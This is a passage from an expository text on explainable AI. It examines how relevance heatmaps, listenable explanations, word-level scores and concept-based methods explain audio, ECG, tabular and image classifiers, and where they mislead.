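Speech is a harder case, and researchers often use the spoken-digit recordings of Becker and colleagues to test it. Becker and colleagues recorded 60 speakers saying each digit from zero to nine 50 times, then trained one kind of network on waveforms and another on spectrograms. The waveform networks recognised 92.5 per cent of the digits and the spectrogram networks 95.8 per cent.

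In the waveform heatmaps, relevance fell mainly on samples with large values, and none fell on the silence the researchers had added to pad each recording. They found the second result intuitively plausible, but the usual LRP rules always give zeros a score of zero, so the blank stretches reveal little about this network.

A deletion test showed that the scores reflected more than loudness. Becker and colleagues set 1 per cent of the samples to zero and measured how many digits the network still recognised. Accuracy was 92 per cent when they chose the samples at random, 85 when they chose the largest and 77 when they chose those with the highest relevance scores. Deleting the loudest samples, which requires no attribution method, could therefore account for about half of the damage. When the task was to tell male from female speakers, they could delete up to 60 per cent of the samples at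 random before accuracy began to fall. The heatmap identified samples that mattered but did not explain why, so the researchers guessed that the network mainly used the overall outline of the wave, which survives as long as enough samples remain in each neighbourhood.

In the spectrogram heatmaps for the male-female task, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the fundamental frequency (the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate) and its first few multiples. Becker and colleagues tested this by stretching the frequency axis of men's spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 and squeezing that of women's by a factor of 0.66, so that each group's voices roughly matched the other's. Accuracy fell from 95.9 to 20.3 per cent, so the network now misidentified the speaker's sex about four times out of five.

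This result is much more convincing than the deletion test. A network that was only confused should score about 50 per cent on a choice between two answers, but this one made the specific mistake that the researchers expected from their reading of the heatmap. The manipulation also moved the resonances of the mouth and throat, which differ between men and women too, so it does not isolate the effect of the fundamental frequency. For the digits, the researchers could not connect the highlighted areas with speech sounds, even on the spectrogram, so frequencies were apparently not the right units for that question.

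The virtual inspection layer also let Vielhaben and colleagues see which frequencies the waveform network relied on. They compared it with a network of the same design trained directly on frequencies. For male speakers, the waveform network relied most on 99 to 156 hertz and on two higher bands near the multiples of that range. For female speakers, it relied on 182 to 255 and 392 to 487 hertz. The lowest band for each sex fits the known range of the fundamental frequency, which is 85 to 155 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women. The network trained on frequencies relied mostly on the fundamental frequency alone, but for women it also used a band at 18 to 20 hertz, which is too low for any voice and must be noise. It was 98 per cent accurate, against 92 for the waveform network, so an engineer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the network that partly relied on noise.

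### City sounds and the trouble with comparing maps

*XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of comparison on street noise. The data were 8,732 short clips in ten classes, such as drilling and dogs barking. A waveform network and a spectrogram network performed about equally well, classifying 54.9 and 53.5 per cent of new clips correctly. The researchers converted the waveform network's relevance into the spectrogram's units and noted the frequency band with the most relevance for each class.

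| Class | Waveform network: top frequency | Correct | Spectrogram network: top frequency | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children playing | 528 Hz | 65% | 482 Hz | 64% |
| Air conditioner | 201 Hz | 89% | 273 Hz | 40% |
| Car horn | 791 Hz | 87% | 201 Hz | 85% |
| Drilling | 1,414 Hz | 52% | 528 Hz | 55% |

The two networks recognised car horns almost equally well but used quite different parts of the sound. Each frequency figure is an average over many clips, so it may lie between two frequencies that the network used. On a siren, the waveform network's relevance followed the rise and fall of the pitch, while the other network's relevance stayed on the same frequencies throughout.

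The spectrogram network correctly recognised one dog bark but mistook another for children playing, and the two heatmaps looked very similar. They differed mainly at the fundamental frequency of the bark. The units are readable here, so a careful reader could find that difference, but nothing in the second heatmap shows that the network's answer was wrong.

It is hard to measure whether a map is easier to read in one set of units than in another. Vielhaben and colleagues used entropy, which is low when a few parts hold most of the relevance and high when the relevance is spread evenly. In the eight-sample example, the time map has an entropy of 2.5 bits and the frequency map 1 bit. On the spoken digits, LRP's frequency maps had the lowest entropy (6.00), as expected. But the time-frequency maps, which look clearest, had a higher entropy (7.26) than the time maps (6.69), which nobody could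 read. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave the same order.

The researchers suspect that the sharp edges of their windows produced faint stripes in the time-frequency maps. Another, simpler reason for the maps' higher entropy is that they have more parts. By the researchers' count, a recording of 8,000 samples has 40,000 parts in the time-frequency map. Spreading the same relevance evenly over five times as many parts raises the entropy by 1.6 (2.3 in bits), far more than the difference of 0.57 that they found. Entropy also depends on how the parts are counted. In the eight-sample example, counting frequency 1 and its mirror as a single part gives the same map an entropy of zero. Entropy, whether higher or lower, is therefore a poor guide to which map people would understand.

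Deletion tests have a similar problem. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that comparing the results across units is unreliable, because deleting a sample and deleting a frequency disturb the sound in different ways. Within each set of units, LRP's scores did best or tied for first.

### Planted noise and the average of a heartbeat

A model can give right answers for a wrong reason by relying on a confounder. Researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's posture. Vielhaben and colleagues planted a confounder in the spoken digits by adding pink noise, a soft rushing sound strongest at low frequencies, to every recording of "zero" and no other digit. A network trained on these recordings was about 94 per cent accurate, the same as one trained on clean recordings. But it answered "zero" for 98 per cent of recordings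 of other digits when the same noise was added to them.

In the time map for a spoken zero, relevance covered most of the recording for both networks. The only visible difference was that the second network's relevance also covered the beginning and the end, where nobody was speaking. In the frequency map, the first network's relevance lay on the voice, while the second network's lay below 50 hertz, where there is only noise.

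The researchers conclude that such a strategy shows only after the change of units, which slightly overstates the case. Relevance in a stretch without speech is suspicious, and someone who knew where the word began might well have investigated it. That clue may come partly from the recordings, though, because under these rules silence can receive relevance if noise has been added but not if it consists of exact zeros. The frequency map is clearly the better evidence, but the people who read it had added the noise themselves, and it is unknown how many readers unaware of the noise would have found it.

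The second case is a claimed discovery about a network that sorted single heartbeats, cut from the electrocardiograms of 47 people, into five types with 95.3 per cent accuracy. In the time map of a normal beat, relevance lay on the sharp spike that appears when the main chambers of the heart contract, which is where a cardiologist would also look. In the frequency map of the same beat, much of the relevance lay on frequency 0, which is the average height of the trace. Across the whole test set, this average had the highest relevance score in 44.3 per cent of beats, and more often in normal ones. Vielhaben and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to rely on the average instead of the features that cardiologists consider.

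That conclusion may be right, but the heatmaps alone do not establish it. Suppose a detector for a bump in the middle of a short trace has weights (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the signal has the same values. The output is 4, and the time map colours exactly the four samples of the bump. The frequency map gives 2 of the 4 points to the average, 1.71 to frequency 1 and its mirror together, and 0.29 to frequency 3 and its mirror together. The average scores highest, although the detector responds to a bump in one particular place, because a bump that rises above zero raises the average of the whole trace. The two maps therefore show the same evidence, one by time and the other by frequency.

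A network that recognised the spike properly could therefore produce the same pattern, especially if the traces had been scaled to positive values. The average might also carry medical information, because the researchers padded each beat to a fixed length, and a shorter beat with more padding has a different average. An experiment could settle this by flattening the trace while keeping its average, then changing the average while keeping the shape, and checking which change alters the network's diagnosis.

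### When the time axis is the better one

Frequency units work poorly when the evidence is a single event, the reverse of the cosine example. If the signal is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the detector has the same weights, the time map assigns all the relevance to sample 3, where the event is. The frequency map assigns one eighth to each of the eight frequencies, so it doesn't show when the event happens.

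Time maps therefore work when the evidence is in one part of the recording and the reader knows what normally happens there. A cardiologist can use a heatmap that colours the stretch of a heart trace just after the spike, because a raised line there is a known sign of a heart attack. Similarly, anyone who can play a street recording can use a heatmap that marks a gunshot or a single bark. Vielhaben and colleagues agree that the time axis may be more informative for such events.

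Most other readers do not meet the second condition. Vielhaben and colleagues cite one comparison in which users preferred seeing similar examples from the training data over seeing a coloured time series.

Explaining a prediction is harder with several sensors, because the heatmap becomes a table with one row per sensor and one column per moment. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial series in which they knew which sensor carried the signal and when. Across recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, the attribution methods generally failed to find the right sensor at the right moment, mainly because they mixed up the sensor and time dimensions. The methods did considerably better when the researchers first worked out which moments mattered and then which sensors mattered at those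 moments. A virtual inspection layer does not solve this, since it treats each channel separately. Vielhaben and colleagues call that a limitation, because a diagnosis may depend on how the channels of an electrocardiogram relate to one another.

### Explanations people can hear

People can listen to the relevant part of a sound recording, an option that brain recordings and tables don't offer. The obvious method, multiplying each sample by its relevance and playing the result, can add tones that were not in the recording. In the eight-sample example, it gives (1, 0.35, 0, −0.35, −1, −0.35, 0, 0.35), which is the original tone at three quarters of its strength plus an overtone at three times the frequency and one quarter of the original's strength. The listener would hear this overtone even though the detector never used it.

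Filtering by frequency avoids this because it can only weaken what is already there. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) turned heatmaps from a network that recognises acoustic scenes into filters that keep the parts of the sound that contributed to the decision. They used Grad-CAM together with Guided Backpropagation. This choice is worrying because Guided Backpropagation heatmaps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

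Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network, the decoder, to choose what to play. It works in four steps:

- The software computes the spectrogram X of the recording, and the classifier makes its prediction ŷ.
- The decoder receives the classifier's internal values and produces a mask M, which says for each moment and frequency whether to keep it.
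- The software multiplies the spectrogram by the mask.
- It converts the result back into sound, using the phases of the original recording.

The classifier works on a compressed kind of spectrogram that cannot be turned back into sound, so the mask applies to the full one. During training, the decoder minimises

λ₁ · L(f(M ⊙ X), ŷ) − λ₂ · L(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), ŷ) + R(M)

where L is the classifier's error measured against its own prediction, ⊙ multiplies position by position, and R penalises large masks. The kept part should lead to the same prediction, and the discarded part should not.

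Paissan and colleagues tested the method on environmental sounds, including mixtures of two clips. Given only the kept part of a mixture, the classifier repeated its prediction in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 35 per cent for Listen-to-Interpret, an earlier method for audible explanations. The comparison favours the new method because its decoder was trained to do more or less what the test measures. In 61 per cent of the mixtures, the classifier was more confident about the kept part than about the whole recording. The mask may have removed an interfering second sound, or the decoder may have found a selection that happens to raise the classifier's confidence.

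Two other checks are more independent. In the first, the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, and the masks lost their focus, as they should. Grad-CAM's heatmaps hardly changed in the same test, although they had changed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on photographs. In the second, the researchers retrained the classifier without the selected parts, and its accuracy fell faster than when they retrained it without randomly chosen parts.

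Fifteen people then listened to explanations of nine recordings. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the sound that belonged to the given class, and were also asked to consider sound quality. On four recordings from the Listen-to-Interpret website, the new method scored 59.1 and the older one 55.1. On five new mixtures, the scores were 64.0 and 50.8. The listeners saw the predicted class while they rated. If they see "dog" on the screen and hear a clean bark, they will give a high rating, whether or not the classifier used the bark. The study measures which explanations people like, but does not show whether they could predict the classifier's behaviour or notice a mistake.

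People can also prefer explanations that reflect the model less faithfully. Paissan and colleagues offer a further training stage that makes the explanation sound more like the original recording. It raised the ratings on the new mixtures from 64.0 to about 67, but the percentage of mixtures in which the kept part made the classifier more confident fell from 61 to between 38 and 46, depending on the settings.

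*AudioMNIST* (Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of the spoken-digit work, compared audible and visual explanations in a study with human participants. The audible explanations were easier to interpret, as one would expect for spoken digits.

Listening does not reveal everything a model may use. A hum below 20 hertz is inaudible, but a network could rely on it, as the frequency network did for female speakers. People may also overlook a faint hiss behind a familiar voice.

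### Words as the units

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) score spoken words, which are larger than samples and already have names. A speech recogniser finds where each word begins and ends. The software then sets the samples of one word to zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. In their example, the model has to identify an action, an object and a place from a household command.

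| Prediction | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Place: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Anyone who speaks English can read this table, unlike a waveform heatmap. In each row, the word one would expect has the highest score. It is unclear why "the" counts for slightly more than "turn" towards "increase". The end of "up" may run into the next word, or the sudden silence may disturb the model. The same analysis over a whole test set revealed a probable fault, which is that the model had linked "pause" correctly with the action "deactivate" but also with "decrease".

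Pastor and colleagues checked the scores by masking the highest-scored words and comparing the effect with that of masking random words. Masking the top words lowered the probability of the action in household commands by 0.62 on average, against 0.29 for random words. Keeping only the top words lowered it by just 0.16, against 0.47 when only random words were kept. For a model that recognises emotions, keeping only the top words lowered the probability by 0.31, against 0.45 for random words. Words are a less suitable unit for that task, presumably because much of the emotion is in the tone of voice.

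For that reason, the method also changes the pitch or speed of the whole recording, or adds echo or background noise, and measures how the prediction changes. For the household command, adding noise lowered the probability of "bedroom" by 0.97, while changing the pitch had almost no effect. These results can be understood without a heatmap over the sound. The researchers describe the explanations as plausible to humans, based on their own reading of examples.

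Choosing words as the units limits what the explanation can show. If the model had relied on a click between two words, or on the room in which one speaker made all his recordings, the word scores could not have shown it directly. *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (2023), a review of models that recognise emotions, calls for new interpretable features for sound, comparable to the named muscle movements that researchers use to describe facial expressions. It found that work on sound lagged behind work on images, and that only four of the papers it covered had tested explanations on users.

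Some recent work uses words instead of colouring the signal. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) first stores written descriptions of a clip in a graph, which a language model then uses to answer questions about the clip. To test whether the answers depended on the descriptions, the researchers replaced the relevant description with one that fitted a wrong answer, and 78.3 per cent of the correct answers became wrong. Substituting the right description corrected 90.9 per cent of the wrong answers. When the question was which language someone was speaking, the first swap made only 8 per cent of the correct answers wrong, because the language was clear from the transcript. Readers can understand the descriptions, and the tests show that the answers depend on them. But the method explains only how the language model used the descriptions, not how the earlier stage produced them from the sound, and audio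 models rather than people checked that the descriptions fitted the sound.

Researchers still use heatmaps to study models of sound. Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, apply DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a model of animal sounds and recommend using several methods together. That advice is harder to follow when nobody can tell from the sound which of two conflicting maps is wrong.

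### Brain recordings, mass spectra and table columns

Brain recordings combine most of these difficulties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes a study that applied LRP to electroencephalography, the measurement of voltages on the scalp, and produced a heatmap for each trial with a score for every data point. Specialists recognise much of what is in such recordings as rhythms, such as waves of 8 to 12 hertz that grow stronger when someone closes their eyes. In a heatmap over instants, a rhythm appears as spots that move when the wave shifts, as with the cosine.

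Two changes of units can help. Plotting relevance by frequency shows the rhythm as a single named band. Adding up each electrode's relevance over time gives one number per electrode. A specialist can read these numbers on an outline of the head, knowing roughly which regions control movement or process vision. But every electrode picks up activity from a wide area, so a network may use one electrode to subtract shared activity from another, and the map will then highlight the first electrode, a suppressor.

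The same review describes how researchers applied Grad-CAM to measurements from solar power plants and compared the resulting maps only by eye, which hardly tests them when people cannot read the inputs.

Mass spectra are in some ways easier to interpret. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and counts how many there are of each mass, so every position on the axis has a physical meaning and does not shift if the measurement starts a moment later. Ethanol, for example, produces peaks at masses 31, 45 and 46. If a heatmap colours these three, a chemist can look them up. But peaks and substances do not match one to one. One substance has many peaks, and a network needs only some of them, so uncoloured peaks do not show that the substance is unimportant. One peak can also belong to several substances. At mass 28, only a very precise instrument can distinguish nitrogen from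 carbon monoxide. The heatmap therefore gives the chemist a list of candidates, and identifying the substance takes further evidence.

Columns of a table usually begin with good names and lose them during preparation. Suppose that a model predicts a health risk from age a and blood pressure b, both measured as distances from the average. Before training, an engineer replaces them with two mixed columns, z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2, and the model learns

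f = 3z₁ + z₂

For a patient with a = 1 and b = 3, the new columns are 2 and −1, and the output is 5. The heatmap gives z₁ a score of 6 and z₂ a score of −1, but a doctor can't use either score. Because the mixing is linear, one can treat it as the first layer of the model and pass the relevance through it. In the original columns, the model is f = 2a + b, so age gets a score of 2 and blood pressure gets 3, which still add up to 5.

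This is the virtual inspection layer again, with a different transformation. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) make the general case for this approach in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. Drawing on their experience building models for decision-makers in other fields, they argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features, so people can't understand even a simple regression if they can't understand its columns. They want engineers to give as much attention to converting features back into a form users understand as to preparing them for the model, and they stress that different users need different forms.

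The conversion requires a record of how the columns were mixed. If a bank publishes only mixed columns to protect its customers, outsiders cannot undo the mixing, and their heatmaps can only show the relevance of unnamed columns.

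## Heatmaps on photographs: location without meaning

Viewers can usually name what a heatmap highlights in a photograph, unlike in a waveform or a table with unnamed columns, but the heatmap still doesn't show which property of that region the classifier used. Longo and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns a 20-year-old's portrait to the class "young adult", with a heatmap that highlights the teeth. The classifier may have used the whiteness of the teeth, the person's smile, or something in that region that no viewer would notice.

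### One heatmap, two different models

Four pixels are enough to show the problem. Suppose a strip of a photograph has the brightness values (2, 0, 2, 0), so that it is striped. One model adds up the brightness, and another responds to the stripes:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

g(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

Both models output 4, and LRP's basic rule gives both the relevance scores (2, 0, 2, 0). Painting the dark pixels white raises f to 8 and lowers g to 0, but the heatmaps are identical, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

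The plain gradient does distinguish the models, because it is (1, 1, 1, 1) for f and (1, −1, 1, −1) for g. But in a photograph of 50,000 pixels, a viewer would have to notice that the signs alternate between neighbouring pixels to tell them apart, and a heatmap of absolute values doesn't show the signs.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One explains the score for "Siberian husky" and the other the score for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Rudin accepts that such maps help find the parts of a photograph that a classifier ignores, but they do not show how it uses the rest. She also objects to printing only the map for the correct class, because readers who never see the flute map will trust both the method and the classifier too much. For high-stakes decisions,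 she prefers models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

One photograph is weak evidence of how often this happens, and part of the resemblance may come from the method. Some backward rules give nearly the same heatmap for any class, as they did for the Persian cat and the spaniel. The display can also hide a difference in total relevance. If "husky" scores 12 and "flute" 0.3, a rule that conserves relevance distributes 12 points in one map and 0.3 in the other. Software that colours the strongest pixel of each map in full red makes the two look alike, but printing the totals would show the difference.

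Two correct heatmaps can look alike even with good rules and common colour scales. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report that heatmaps for different bird species almost always highlight the head or upper body. The heatmaps may be entirely faithful, since species differ in those areas. For a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker, the strongest colours lay on the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but nobody could tell from the heatmap whether the network had used the colour of these features, their shape or both.

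Measuring location more precisely does not show what the network detected there. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a heatmap covers each labelled part of an object, from 0 to 1, and uses a language model to turn the results into a written report. On 4,598 photographs, the median score was 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.39 for VGG-16. Engineers can compare networks this way without inspecting thousands of heatmaps. But a sentence such as "the network relies on the head" still only gives a location, which readers can easily forget when the report is fluent.

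### Photographs with 95 per cent of their pixels removed

The missing property would matter less if networks used the same properties as people. Carter, Jain and colleagues tested this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) by looking for the smallest part of a photograph that is enough for a confident answer. A subset of pixels is sufficient if the class probability stays above a threshold, such as 99 per cent, when every other pixel is replaced with an average value. To find such a subset, the software repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least.

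They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as birds and ships. For each test photograph, they kept the 5 per cent of pixels that survived longest in the search, about 51 pixels, and masked the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Full photographs | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, trained and tested on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
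| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |

The networks in the first three columns of figures were trained on full photographs. On average, they were slightly more confident on the 51 selected pixels than on the whole photograph.

People could rarely classify the photographs from these pixels. Four participants classified 100 of the reduced photographs, all of which the networks had originally classified correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. The participants were right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people who see full photographs. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and colour may explain why the participants did better than that, because a few blue pixels suggest sky and therefore a bird, an aeroplane or a ship.

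The results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The network Inception v3 needed an average of 9 per cent of the pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence, and these pixels were often near the edges of the photograph. For a pizza, they were mostly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

These experiments show that a few pixels are sufficient, but not that the network relied on them when it saw the whole photograph. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applies the gradient-based version of the search to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. For the same photograph, the search found subsets of pixels that gave more than 90 per cent confidence in any class, including wrong ones. The published examples cover four photographs and five randomly chosen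 classes. Because the search can produce any answer, it resembles an attack on the network more than an explanation of its original decision.

This also casts doubt on the last column of the table. The software selected the pixels in each photograph to support the first network's answer, so the selection may reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to infer the answer from it. Carter and colleagues consider the subsets genuine patterns in the data, partly because subsets chosen with one type of network could also train another. But networks trained on full photographs classified each other's subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, while a second ResNet18 with a different random starting point classified them with 25.8 per cent accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that there are many valid patterns a network can use, but the result would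 be just as likely if the subsets depended on quirks of one network's weights.

One of their remedies, hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, is useful whichever explanation is right. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent on ordinary photographs but raised it from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent on distorted ones.

### Patterns too faint to see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of selected pixels by testing networks on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes that make a network err. Most earlier researchers had treated them as malfunctions, but Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes alter patterns that do predict the class.

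They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With the label y coded as 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label when an opponent makes the most harmful small change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

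A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and vary independently by about 0.25. In photographs of dogs, each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.005 lighter or darker, following a fixed pattern, and in photographs of cats the pattern is reversed. People couldn't see this pattern, but a model could add up how far each pixel is from its overall average, switching the sign for pixels that are darker in dogs. The total would be about 50 for dogs and −50 for cats, with a typical error of 25, so its sign would give the right answer about 98 per cent of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 against the photograph's pattern would reverse nearly all the model's answers.

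Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". In one version, they drew the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so everything people could see in the photographs indicated the wrong class. They then trained new networks on these photographs alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

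| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the fixed wrong labels would call every dog a cat and score zero. The network was right more than four times as often as chance, and it could only have learned this from the imperceptible changes. Some visible evidence may have leaked into the version with random labels, but the fixed labels largely rule out that explanation.

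Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model. The experiment supports this for classifiers in general, but it does not measure how much a network relies on faint patterns in a particular photograph when it could also use visible ones.

### What later studies found

Later researchers have questioned whether these patterns are properties of the photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on photographs that contained only non-robust features. They used four training methods, one with labels and three without, such as having the network reconstruct hidden patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, compared with what a network trained on ordinary photographs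 had learned. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31 per cent of the usual accuracy and robust features gave 79 per cent.

They describe the non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one method of training, which is a good reason not to treat the patterns as discoveries about dogs and cats. But a person reading the heatmap of a classifier trained with labels still has to take these features into account, because that is the method for which the shortcuts work.

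Other studies narrow the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so a small pattern that looks meaningless alone may be part of something recognisable, perhaps a texture such as fur. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. So an adversarial example is not necessarily evidence of an invisible feature.

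A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share units. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it may be a major cause of adversarial examples. In small models, changing the amount of superposition changed how well the models resisted attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, also changed the amount of superposition, both in small models and in ResNet18. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), this happens because such training makes the network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. On artificial data, the abandoned features were exactly the non-robust ones.

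This suggests changing the model instead of its explanation, as Ilyas and colleagues also recommend. That is at best a partial remedy, since Carter and colleagues found apparently meaningless sufficient subsets in an adversarially trained network too. Philosophers also dispute whether a predictive pattern that people cannot recognise is a feature or an artefact. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use such patterns ourselves if we could recognise them.

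### How a viewer supplies the meaning

When the model that adds up 10,000 faint deviations is given a photograph of a black dog against a grey wall, the relevance of each pixel is its deviation from the average, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the pattern. Black pixels deviate most, so the strongest scores fall on the dog, with positive and negative ones mixed together. If the software takes absolute values and blurs the result slightly, which is common, the heatmap shows a red dog. The model made no use of the dog's shape and would have done equally well with a cat-shaped patch of dog pattern. Although every score is correct, a viewer would naturally draw the wrong conclusion that the model had recognised the shape.

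Strong colours on a watermark make people suspicious. When the colours fall on a dog, viewers get no warning because that is where they expect the colours to be.

Efforts to make heatmaps clearer can make this worse. Kohlbrenner and colleagues rated combinations of LRP rules by how much relevance fell inside a box around the object. If a model relied on a pattern spread over the whole photograph, a faithful heatmap would score badly. Ilyas and colleagues warn that pushing explanations towards human expectations hides features the model uses. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation should look meaningless.

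Someone who suspects that a particular property affects the output can test this by editing the photograph. In the portrait, they could darken the teeth but keep the smile, then close the mouth, and compare the outputs. This works well for properties that people think of and can change separately, but a heatmap does not show which properties to test.

### Testing a concept chosen in advance

A different approach is to explain the output in terms of concepts, which are patterns inside the model that people try to name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential version in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst proceeds as follows:

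- Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
- Run both sets through the network and record the values of the units in one chosen layer.
- Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v.
- For each photograph of a zebra, compute how the class score would change if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction.
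- Report the percentage of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

If a is the list of the layer's values for one photograph and h(a) is the class score that the remaining layers compute from them, the fourth step is

S = ∇h(a) · v

In the small network used for LRP, the output is h₁ + 2h₂, so the gradient at the hidden layer is (1, 2). A concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives S = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so moving towards it would raise the output. The direction (0.6, −0.8) gives S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the output would fall.

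Almost any set of photographs produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard concepts whose results do not differ from those of random vectors. This helps rule out chance results, but it does not correct for badly chosen examples. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, the vector may represent grass. The final percentage also depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect for every zebra photograph scores 100 per cent.

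The result identifies a property, which a heatmap cannot do, and nobody has to interpret single pixels. The method may therefore suit inputs that people cannot read, provided someone can sort the examples. For instance, an engineer could compare recordings made with a machine's fan on and off without being able to recognise the fan in the waveform. But the method tests only concepts the analyst has thought of, and it does not show where they appear in an input.

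### Following one channel back to the photograph

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, starts from patterns the network has already learned. The channels of a convolutional layer are the feature maps that Grad-CAM also uses. CRP runs LRP backwards from the class score as usual. At a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and continues down to the pixels. With the basic rule, the step at that layer is

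Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for all others. The result is a heatmap for that channel's part of the decision.

The two hidden units in the small network can stand for two channels. At the input (1, 2), the network's output is 5, which gives h₁ a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of 2. Tracing relevance back through h₁ alone gives the inputs scores of (1, 2), and tracing it through h₂ alone gives scores of (4, −2). These two heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, (5, 0), where x₂'s scores of 2 and −2 cancel.

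To find out what a channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues add up its relevance over all positions in each photograph of a large collection. They then show the photographs with the highest totals, masked to leave only the parts that the channel's heatmap highlights. They rank photographs by relevance because a channel can be very active without contributing to the answer. Researchers had usually chosen the photographs with the highest activation (the largest values in the channel). In one network, several channels responded to different kinds of buttons. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

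For the Northern Flicker, the most relevant channels included those the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted plumage on the body was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. In a set of portraits, ordinary heatmaps highlighted the eyes for three age groups. With the added examples, the researchers interpreted the same region as large irises in a young child, more visible white of the eye in a young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs in someone over 60.

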